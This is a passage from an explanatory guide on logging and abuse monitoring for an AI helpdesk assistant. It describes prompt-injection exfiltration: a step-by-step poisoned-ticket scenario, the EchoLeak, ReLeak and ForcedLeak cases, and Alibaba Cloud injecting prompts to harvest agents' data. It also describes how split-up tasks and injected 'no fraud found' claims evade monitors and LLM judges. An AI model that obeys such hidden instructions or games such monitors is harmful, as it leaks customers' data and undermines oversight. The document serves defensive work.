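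When an employee approves an action, the log should include the preview they saw. If the screen omitted the amount, an employee who clicked "approve" agreed to less than someone reading the log would otherwise assume. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest asking, before launch, whether people get a faithful preview of the action.

A prompt hash lets an investigator check that a stored prompt is the one the model received, because identical prompts give identical hashes. But changing a single letter gives an unrelated hash, so an investigator can't use hashes to find out that forty accounts sent slightly different versions of the same attack.

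### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A company can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, the data software emits about its own operation, so that different monitoring tools can read it. OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation. The helpdesk refund would produce spans for searching the shop's files, calling the model and running the refund tool.

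The AI part of the OpenTelemetry standard is unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that all the AI conventions were still marked "Development". Names can still change, so Holloran advises developers to pin the version they use and not to build a dashboard whose fields they can't rename.

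The defaults matter more to an investigator than the names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which predates the move, requires logging the operation and the provider, and recommends logging the response ID, the model that replied and the name of any tool. Messages, system prompts, document IDs, search queries, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in because they may be sensitive or very large. With the defaults, the helpdesk's log would show that the refund tool ran, but not the amount, the order or which returns policy the model read.

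The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes evaluation scores, which could hold detector results, but it has no fields for the tenant, a permission decision or a human approval. The SaaS company must add these itself. It can now get part of the trace from some providers. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) describes an Anthropic feature, in public beta since October, that exports OpenTelemetry traces to a customer's own monitoring tools. But the permission check and the payment happen in the SaaS company's code, so only the company can record them.

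OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text reused from a cache, while Anthropic's excludes it. Holloran warns that charting the two counts together makes heavily cached Anthropic calls look almost free. A monitor that checks for jumps in token use could also raise a false alarm when a tenant switches between the two providers, so the company should convert the counts to a common definition before storing them.

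OpenTelemetry says a company can leave message text unrecorded, put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. It suggests putting text in the spans mainly for settings such as testing. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, because the company can then give fewer people access to the text than to the rest of the log. The last row of the sample record follows this pattern.

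### How much text to keep

Metadata-only logging records facts about an event but not its text. The helpdesk company can still see that one account sent 200 emails in an hour or collected nine refunds in a week. It can't see whether the emails posed as a bank, whether a ticket contained hidden instructions, or whether the assistant was ruder to some customers than to others. Although OpenTelemetry treats tool arguments as content, a refund's amount and order number belong in the metadata, because they reveal far less than a message does and nobody can check the refunds without them.

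Full-text logging lets investigators read everything that passed through the assistant, though they still can't tell whether the boots were really split. It also creates a second copy of tenants' correspondence, often stored somewhere less secure. Holloran notes that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database, and that prompts can exceed the size limits of many tracing tools. If the tool truncates long texts, an instruction hidden on page nine of an attachment may be missing from a log that looks complete.

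Sampling keeps the text of a random share of conversations. At 1%, the helpdesk would keep 10,000 a month, enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs. Sampling is a poor way to investigate a particular incident, because there is a 99% chance that the conversation wasn't kept. Even a fault that occurs 100 times a month has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of leaving no example in the sample. If an attacker splits a phishing job across three conversations, the chance of keeping all three is one in a million. Choosing 1% of accounts and keeping all their conversations raises that chance to one in a hundred, provided the attacker uses only one account.

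OpenTelemetry recommends recording a few fields, such as the operation and the requested model, at the start of a span so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the span. That is too early to know whether the conversation will end in a refund, so a company that wants to keep every trace with a refund has to hold all traces temporarily and decide after the conversation.

If a company logs AI conversations only with customers' consent, it misses everyone who declines, and people who plan to misuse the product have good reason to decline. The logs also won't be representative of other customers. When GitLab planned its opt-in setting for storing AI conversations, it estimated from industry benchmarks that 15% to 25% of paying customers would agree, according to GitLab's *Opt-In Setting for AI Interactions Data Collection*. At that rate, the helpdesk company would have text from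 75 to 125 of its 500 tenants. If an attacker aimed a hidden instruction at any other tenant, the logs would contain only metadata.

A reasonable compromise is to keep metadata for every conversation, hold the full text for a few days while detectors examine it, and then delete the text of all but the flagged conversations and a random sample. The sample is needed because a company that keeps only flagged conversations deletes the evidence of what its detectors miss. Software can also group conversations by topic and report totals, so employees can see broad patterns without reading individual messages.

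### GitLab's rules

GitLab, a SaaS company, publishes its rules on what to log from its AI features. These features, sold as GitLab Duo, answer questions, write code and run agents inside customers' projects. *LLM logging*, a guide for GitLab's own developers, prohibits logging user inputs and complete prompts containing user data unless explicitly permitted. A setting called expanded logging controls the exceptions.

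GitLab's *Logged events* says that the standard log includes the tool that the chat picked, errors, retries and refusals of access. Expanded logging is needed to record prompts, answers and the result of the permission check when a user asks for a summary of the comments on an issue. The standard log can therefore show that GitLab refused somebody access, but not that this check let somebody in, which is the more important fact when investigating a leak. A helpdesk company should always log both outcomes, since "allowed" and a rule number contain no private text.

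GitLab says in its data usage rules that it keeps chat and workflow history on GitLab.com to combat abuse, and otherwise keeps inputs and outputs only with the customer's consent. Customers who turn on data collection for its agents share full prompts and responses, tool calls and their results, including the context of sessions already under way. GitLab leaves out user IDs, email addresses and project identifiers, but doesn't remove any that users type into their prompts. It uses this data only to debug and improve the service. The records suit that purpose, but without user IDs they would be of little use for finding an employee who wrote phishing emails.

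GitLab's newer audit events, still in beta, are closer to what an investigator needs. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types, with separate events for a tool call, its response, its failure and its retry. This detail would help with refunds, where a retry after a lost response might pay a customer twice. But storage of these events is off by default, so customers need to turn it on before an incident. For some agent tasks, GitLab records only metadata.

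GitLab gives each request a correlation ID that appears in the logs of its own components. GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* notes that the ID is absent from the model provider's logs, which GitLab doesn't control. The sample record therefore also contains the provider's response ID.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to the helpdesk's logs once the shoe shop starts selling to people in Germany. Under the GDPR, personal data includes any information that relates to an identifiable person, so an order number usually counts even when the log contains no name.

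Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It must limit the data to what those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. "Monitoring" is too vague a purpose to determine which data is needed. If the purpose is "detecting fraudulent refunds", the company can tell that it needs amounts, accounts and dates, but not customers' unrelated personal remarks.

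A company's reasons for keeping chat history can change as its product grows. GitLab explained in its version 17.6 documentation that it kept chat history so that users could return to earlier topics. It later added trust-and-safety purposes to its retention documentation. Before searching old conversations for abuse, a helpdesk company that makes a similar change should check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one and tell its tenants.

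Each purpose also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The natural basis for security monitoring is legitimate interests, which requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data. The recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, recognise fraud prevention and network security as such interests, but network security only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. Consent is a poor fit because people must be free to refuse or withdraw it. A shop manager who opts in to sharing conversations doesn't consent for the shoppers, so using their messages still requires a legal basis. If a shopper mentions an illness or her religion, Article 9 requires a further justification.

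The shop decides why and how to use its customers' data, which makes it the controller. The SaaS company is the processor and may act only on the shop's documented instructions. The model provider is normally a further processor, and the SaaS company needs the shop's authorisation to bring it in. Under Article 28, a processor that starts deciding the purposes itself counts as a controller for that processing. If the SaaS company compares all 500 tenants' traffic to protect its own business from fraud, it is probably a controller for that monitoring. This may be lawful, but the company then needs its own legal basis and must answer to the shoppers directly. The contract should state which monitoring the company does for the tenants and which it does for itself.

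### When abuse monitoring collects too much

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, showed how monitoring for abuse can become an intrusion. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, his requests began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text instructing the agent to send his computer's login name, the email address in his Git settings, his public IP address and code repository address, and the agent's task, instructions and available tools.

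On 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that frequent calls had triggered a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did, but the company hasn't said whether it received data from anyone. Its explanation is also incomplete, because the developer could trigger the response with a single request, as long as it carried the tool's exact identifying string. But he tested on only one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

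Preventing abuse is a legitimate purpose, but it is hard to see why that required a repository address or an agent's private instructions. Alibaba Cloud already knew the account and its request rate, and could have slowed the account down or asked its owner to log in again. Instead it used prompt injection, which a person who had left the agent to work alone might never have noticed. A helpdesk company that needs more information about a suspicious user should ask the user openly.

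The case also shows what metadata-only logging can miss when a company's own agents call outside services. Such a log would have recorded a series of failed requests but not the demand for data, which was in the text of the responses.

### Protecting the stored record

The first protection is to remove unneeded data before the software writes the log, because later copies and backups are hard to clean. A simple redaction program that searches for patterns such as 16-digit card numbers will miss card numbers written in words, and it may mistake a long parcel number for a card number. It will also leave in statements like "I'm the only vet in the village", which can identify someone as surely as a name.

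A redaction tool also can't catch anything in text that doesn't pass through it. GitLab uses a scanner called Gitleaks to remove passwords and access keys before text goes to a model, including text from tool results and messages to its agentic chat. The scanner doesn't run when people use GitLab Duo Chat through the web interface, where someone could easily paste a key. The helpdesk company should test each route into its log separately by sending invented card numbers and keys through tickets, attachments and tool results, then searching the log for them.

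Too much redaction destroys evidence. If the software replaces every email address with the word "EMAIL", nobody can tell whether the assistant sent the order history to its owner or to a stranger. Pseudonyms solve this. If the software hashes each address with a secret key, as it does for safety identifiers, the same address always gets the same code. If the shop and a bookshop use different keys, an employee who sees both logs can't link a person's purchases across them, but a fraud detector also can't tell when the same thief targets both shops. A company could keep separate keys by default and let a small fraud team link records when it has a reason. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR for a company that holds the keys.

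These measures matter because logs leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, software access keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it isn't known whether anyone else had already copied the data.

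Separating data by tenant limits the damage from such a mistake. The database itself should require a tenant ID for every query, so that if a programmer forgets a filter, the query fails instead of returning other customers' conversations. Encrypting each tenant's text with a different key also helps, as long as the keys are stored separately from the text. Customers that run both GitLab and its AI gateway on their own servers can keep detailed logs there, and GitLab doesn't receive them. This is the strongest separation, but it prevents GitLab from searching those logs for abuse.

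Employees could also misuse the logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders with log access among their types of attacker, and recommend splitting duties between people, requiring approvals and keeping audit logs. At the helpdesk company, an investigator might open one tenant's text for 24 hours after giving a case number. Every search and every conversation read would go into a second record, which the investigator must not be able to edit. The assistant should not have any tool that can change or delete logs, because an attacker could then use a hidden instruction to make it remove evidence of what it did.

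Finally, the company has to decide when to delete each copy of the data, and the retention periods often differ. GitLab keeps raw data on how customers use its AI features for three months if they don't have the ClickHouse database, and currently has no retention policy for those who do. A helpdesk company might keep ordinary message text for 30 days, flagged conversations until it closes the case, and refund amounts, permission decisions and approvals for a year. A shop that uses the helpdesk may not notice wrong refunds until it closes its quarterly accounts, when the messages would be gone but the refund amounts would still be available. If a tenant uses the product for hiring in the EU, the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs will eventually apply too.

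A shopper can also ask for her data to be erased. The request goes to the shop as controller, and the SaaS company must help erase the data, including from its logs, unless there is a legal reason to keep some of it, such as a legal claim over the refund. Pseudonyms make this practical because the company can compute her code and search for it. A company can't reliably find one person's messages in a log without user identifiers, such as GitLab's opt-in data, but Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require it to collect extra identifying data just to make that possible.

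## How is misuse by users detected?

Most misuse of a business product is mundane. In the helpdesk, a tenant's employee, or a thief who has opened a trial account, might use the assistant to write and send phishing emails or spam. A shopper might persuade it to pay a refund by falsely claiming that a parcel never came or that staff had already promised the money. Other people use it to harass someone, or try to make it produce sexual or other banned content. Some use a shop's support chat for help with homework or code, at the SaaS company's expense.

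OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. Much of this resembles the ordinary work of a support assistant, which also writes polite messages, translates them and replies quickly all day. Free riding can also be more serious than using the assistant for homework. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

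### Turning a use policy into labels

People can follow a rule such as "don't use the assistant to deceive anyone", but to build a detector, you have to restate the rule as a question that can be answered about a particular piece of text.

*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small, three-billion-parameter guard model that answers such questions. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the text to judge. The model gives each answer a raw score, and the software combines the scores into exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)), a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, the standard threshold for flagging, and a "yes" score 1 higher than the "no" score gives 0.73.

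The developers trained the model on examples in which the same harmful text gets a "yes" to one question and a "no" to another. This teaches it to answer the question it was given instead of saying "yes" to anything unpleasant. This matters because text that is fine in a tool for security researchers may be harmful in a mental-health service.

For the helpdesk, the translation might look like this:

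| Rule in the use policy | Question for the detector | What it has to read |
|---|---|---|
| No tricking people out of money or passwords | Does this email ask for payment details or a password under a false identity? | The email, its links and the tenant's name |
| No false refund claims | Does the customer's story conflict with the order record? | The whole trace |
| No harassment | Does this message threaten or demean the recipient? | The message, and sometimes earlier ones |
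| No sexual content | Does this text contain sexual content? | The message |
| Customer support only | Is this request unrelated to the tenant's products or orders? | The request and a description of the tenant |

Suppose an employee of the shoe shop asks the assistant to email 60 people: "Your card was declined. Please update your payment details within 24 hours or we will cancel your order." Real shops and phishers both send this message every day, so you can't tell from the wording whether the request is misuse. That depends on whether the 60 people have unpaid orders and whether the link leads to the shop's own payment page, and ordinary code can check both.

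The policy should therefore record the decision as a worked example. The request is allowed if both facts check out, violates the policy if the email poses as another company, and otherwise goes to a person for review. Some guard models have a label for such unclear cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that sorts requests into safe, unsafe and "controversial". The "controversial" label covers requests that contain nothing explicitly prohibited but whose intent or context is open to misreading. In the helpdesk, that label could trigger the check of orders and links.

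### Counting requests and checking single messages

The cheapest detector counts emails, refunds, tokens and dollars for each account, and raises an alert or stops the account when a total passes a limit. It costs almost nothing and, because it reads no text, works even if the company logs only metadata. A spending limit is also the best protection against a stolen key.

A fixed limit will inconvenience a shoe shop in the week of its winter sale, so it helps to compare each account with its own past use as well. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions comparing unusual spikes with an account's typical pattern of use. Limits on length help against free riders in particular, because a chat whose replies are capped at 150 words is little use for writing an essay. OpenAI recommends capping both the text a user can enter and the tokens the model can return.

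Patient or well-organised users stay below such limits. The largest fraud in Anthropic's 2026 report was a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI personas as real people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each persona averaged around 36 messages a day, fewer than a busy support agent sends.

The next step up is to scan each message. OpenAI's Moderation API does this for free, and a company can request the scores in the same call that generates the reply. It scores messages for general harms such as harassment, violence and sexual content, but has no category for refund fraud. A guard model that accepts written questions can cover more of the company's own policy. One as small as Shieldstral can run on the company's own hardware, so no additional vendor sees the customers' text. Either tool should check the assistant's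 reply as well as the user's request.

Checking messages one at a time can't find harm that depends on facts outside the message. In the dating-app case, the messages were harmful because the people receiving them had paid to talk to a human. The operator's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

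### Asking a language model to judge the conversation

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the policy, perhaps some worked examples, and a whole trace, and returns a score or label with its reasons. It suits refund fraud better than a guard model. For example, a shopper might write, "Sam on your team approved this yesterday," and the assistant issues the refund. The message is harmless by itself, but a judge that also reads the ticket's history can flag that nobody called Sam ever replied and that the courier recorded a signature on delivery.

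Many companies can afford to judge every conversation this way, though the cost isn't trivial. If the average trace has 4,000 tokens and the judge costs $0.50 per million tokens, judging a million conversations a month costs $2,000. A judge at ten times the price would cost $20,000. Judging also takes time, so the company might hold a large refund until the judge has checked the conversation, but judge most conversations after they end.

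A judge is also open to attack, because it reads text that the suspect wrote. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including work on prompt injections that make a judge pick the attacker's preferred answer. For example, a shopper could write in a ticket that a supervisor has reviewed the conversation and found no fraud. The company should clearly mark the trace as evidence and enforce hard limits on refunds in code that no text can override.

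Some judges are also biased towards whichever of two candidates is presented first. Scoring each conversation separately against the written rule is therefore a safer way to detect misuse than asking which of two conversations looks worse.

### Harmful jobs split into harmless steps

A detector can classify every conversation correctly and still miss an attack if no single conversation contains the harm. The phishing job spread over three days, described earlier, is an example of such a decomposition attack. In the notation of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ together achieve a harmful aim although no single one does, so scoring each request separately can miss the attack. Lowering the detection threshold helps little, because honest people send the same requests. Web designers ask for login pages, for example, and shops ask for password-reset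 emails.

The benchmark also defines a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until the tool call that completes the harmful task. In the helpdesk, the window for phishing closes when the agent sends the emails, so a detector has to assess the steps together before then.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task into steps. They gave nine models two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and delivered the steps in three ways. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs on average with everything in one prompt, 26% with one step per message in a single conversation, and 37.4% with a fresh conversation for each step. Success meant that the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist, an arbitrary threshold. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed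 no meaningful increase, but an attacker only needs splitting to work on the model behind the product.

Each session looked innocent, as the phishing steps show. One step copied an organisation's login page, supposedly for a website migration, with a "demo" banner on it. Another drafted a password-reset email. A later one tidied the page by removing demo content.

The Magnet detector keeps a tally for each user. After every session, a language model reads only what the assistant produced and ticks items on a list, such as a form that captures passwords or a template for a phishing email. Magnet combines the ticks from all of a user's sessions and flags anyone who has collected a set share of the items one attack requires. It ignores the reasons users give for their requests, since anyone can claim to be a student. Repeated or harmless sessions neither add nor remove ticks, so users can't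 hide the evidence by running more of them.

In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. A third detector, which picked out each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions, so a company could get much of it with a simpler design. Magnet has two weaknesses that matter for a helpdesk. Experts must list the parts of each attack in advance. Ticks also never expire, so an honest web agency could collect a suspicious-looking set of them over several years.

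Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts across 16 organisations to build malware and a phishing portal, splitting the work into harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the operator spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

### Linking sessions, accounts and payments

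The company can add up the steps only if it knows that the same person took them. This is easy within one account, except that there is a lot of text to review. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together for signs of misuse. This takes less computation than rereading everything, but the first summary may leave out a detail that becomes important only later.

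To detect misuse spread across several accounts, the company needs signals that are harder to change than an email address. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses. Suppose six trial tenants sign up in one afternoon with the same card, and each begins by importing a long list of addresses and drafting payment reminders. A reviewer would have reason to look closer even if no single email looked suspicious. None of these signals proves misuse on its own, because a whole office can share one IP address, and a bookkeeper may pay for several honest shops with one card.

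This approach fails if an attacker's identities can't be linked. Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten defences under that condition in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), and every one either failed to stop the attacks or rejected too many legitimate requests. This is a good reason to make new identities hard to create. OpenAI advises companies to require a login, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

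A shop can't require identification from a customer who asks where a parcel is, but refund fraud still leaves traces because every refund is tied to an order with a delivery address and a card. If nine claims of split soles come from one address in a month, the refund records will show it, even if each claim gives a different name.

Decisions about whole accounts are sometimes wrong too. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Most people with a banned account never appealed, so the figures don't give the overall error rate. A helpdesk company with 500 paying tenants has good reason to have a person review the case before it suspends one of them.

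### Reading the model's activations

A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise misuse from these activations. Because the model already computes them, a probe can score every token with very little extra computation while the model is still writing.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to detect help with hacking in its own model, Beam. Beam has about 501 billion parameters and the probe about 350,000. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score at each token also reflects what came before.

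The team trained it on 52,387 agent conversations, some from real use and some from an automated attacker that tried to get agents to do harmful things. A language model split the conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers didn't determine a label, the model left the chunk unlabelled.

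The test used another 6,282 conversations. For a fair comparison, the team set each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations, slightly above the 5% limit. A text detector, the language model Kimi K3 with the same hacking policy in its prompt, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks.

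The gap between the probe and Kimi K3 depends heavily on what counts as a detection. When a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation is enough, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. At this setting, the probe's main strength was locating the harm, which matters much more for stopping an agent mid-task than for choosing which conversations to review later. With a stricter limit of 1% on false alarms, the probe also led on whole conversations, at 80.2% to 64.9%. On isolated requests, however, text detectors did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

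A language model produced the labels, so the 93.1% figure only measures agreement with that model. The test excluded chunks the model couldn't label, which are probably the hard cases. The team also replayed successful attacks by an outside red-teaming agent. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

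With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6%. Running it on the same processor as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The helpdesk company can't use any of this while it buys its model through an API, because the provider returns only text and the activations stay on the machines that run the model. To use a probe, the company would have to host its own model or feed its logged conversations through a second, self-hosted model, much as Alfano and colleagues did with conversations that other models had produced. But the second option would mean paying to run a large model just to read conversations, so the probe would no longer be cheap. A probe also works for only one model and one policy. Detecting refund fraud would require thousands of labelled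 examples of it, and the company would have to retrain the probe whenever it changed models.

Without hosting anything, companies can run a cheaper check first and send only the uncertain cases to a language model. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes did better than language-model checks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate fell further when the researchers trusted the probe only at very high or very low scores and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In the helpdesk, a guard model could replace the probe. At the prices assumed earlier, having a language model judge 8% of conversations would cost $160 a month instead of $2,000 for all of them.

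### Finding misuse that nobody listed

Detectors are designed to find harms that someone anticipated, so they can easily miss new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence operation that used Claude to decide when its fake social media accounts should comment on, like or re-share other people's posts. A filter for harmful text has little to detect when the model's output is a decision to like a post.

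*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this problem. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done. Software then converts the descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the embeddings into groups, and another model call gives each group a title and a summary. The system arranges these thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad category such as "writing" and work down to more specific ones.

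Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a month of the helpdesk's conversations would cost about $490 at the same rate. To test accuracy, the team ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff examined the accounts before Anthropic removed them. A group is only a reason to investigate, because its title may be wrong and it may include innocent people.

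The same method can check other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and Anthropic's classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A helpdesk company might find this way that its phishing detector flags every genuine "card declined" notice, or hardly works in German.

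Clustering finds only what many conversations have in common. One shopper with one very good lie will never form a group.

It also conflicts with privacy. In its ordinary runs, Clio leaves out personal details, discards small groups and has a model check the summaries, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups that remained. These safeguards are rules of thumb, however, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from this kind of summary. *Urania* (2025) offers a stricter alternative based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the published result.

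Such protection makes some abuse harder to catch. If the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it would miss a gang that needed only 30 to prepare its phishing emails. Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it runs Clio for safety purposes. Those results can be traced to accounts, and only a few employees may see them. A SaaS company could likewise give its product team protected summaries and a small abuse team traceable ones, if its contracts with tenants allow it.

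Published threat reports are another source of ideas because they show how the parts of a scheme work together. They don't show how common any kind of misuse is, since they describe the most notable cases, which Anthropic itself says are not typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators combined their own use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the same findings, adds that such activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

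A helpdesk may therefore see only the last step of a fraud. A thief can write a phishing email with another model and paste it in to be sent, so the company should check all outgoing emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Some reports also list the web domains the criminals used, and the company can search its logs for links to them the same day.

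## How are prompt injection and data leaks detected?

In indirect prompt injection, the harmful instruction is in a ticket, attachment or web page that the assistant reads while helping a user. Unlike the misuse described so far, this attack doesn't require a user with harmful intent, and an honest employee can trigger it by clicking an ordinary button.

### Why models follow instructions hidden in data

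A language model receives the SaaS company's instructions, the shop's returns policy and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens. The software can label each part, and providers train models to give the system prompt priority over retrieved text, but training only makes a model more likely to follow the right instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, because the same network processes every token.

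In a helpdesk, data and instructions are also hard to separate. For example, a ticket might say "Please send the replacement to my office," which is an instruction the assistant should follow. Ignoring everything customers ask for would prevent injection, but it would also make the assistant useless.

Prompt injection becomes dangerous when a feature reads text from outsiders, can reach private data and can send data out. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to send data out by putting an image in its reply, because the user's browser will request the image from its server. If the image's web address contains a customer's name, the server's owner receives the name. The helpdesk assistant meets all three conditions because it reads tickets that anyone can submit, can look up orders and sends email.

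### One poisoned ticket, step by step

Suppose a stranger asks the shoe shop about a late parcel and hides an instruction in white-on-white text, as in the earlier attack example. The instruction tells the model to look up another customer, whose email address the stranger knows, and include her order history in the reply. An employee opens the ticket, sees only the question and clicks a button to have the assistant answer it.

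| Step | What the log shows | Evidence of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ticket arrives | Ticket ID, tenant, author's pseudonym, injection score | A high score, if the detector recognises the wording |
| 2. The employee clicks "answer" | The employee's pseudonym, the prompt version | None |
| 3. The software gives the model the ticket and the returns policy | IDs and versions of both documents | None, unless the software also records hidden text |
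| 4. The model asks for the other customer's orders | The search tool, its arguments, and "allowed", because the assistant may read all the shop's orders | The orders don't belong to the ticket's author |
| 5. The model asks to send the reply | The email tool, the recipient, a reference to the text | The text contains another customer's orders |
| 6. The mail server accepts the email | "Success" and a message ID | None that is new, and the data has gone |

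Most of these entries look ordinary on their own. Checking whether the email goes to an unfamiliar address doesn't help here, because the assistant's job is to reply to whoever wrote in. The best evidence is the mismatch between steps 1 and 4, which the company can find only if the log records whose order the assistant read as well as the order number. The order's owner is metadata, so this check works even if the company keeps no message text.

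Steps 4 to 6 may take only a few seconds. A program that compares the two customers overnight will find the leak, but only a check that runs before step 6 can stop it.

### Copilot, Agentforce and bunq

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on it that began with an email from an outsider. When an employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, Copilot also retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Its answer included an image with the data encoded in the image's address, and the browser fetched the image without a click. The attack got past Copilot's classifier for injection attempts, a filter that removed external links, and browser settings that blocked unapproved sites.

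The security company Aim Security found the flaw. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed it in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. Its severity rating is 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

On 3 December 2026, the same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three began with an email the victim didn't have to open. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* how each attack got the data out. In the first, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data. In the second, Copilot saved a document with a link containing the data, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed the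 file and sent the data out. The third ran code in a sandbox that was meant to have no network access. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the last one on 15 November.

Salesforce's Agentforce agents read the customer and sales records that companies keep in its customer relationship management (CRM) software. Anyone can add a record by posing as a potential customer on a standard web form. In 2025 Noma Labs showed that instructions planted through this form could make an agent send CRM data to an outside server, a flaw it named ForcedLeak. Salesforce restricted which sites could receive data, but its list of approved domains included expired ones, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. An attacker could register one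 of these domains and collect the data. Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company called the list a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for when an injection succeeds.

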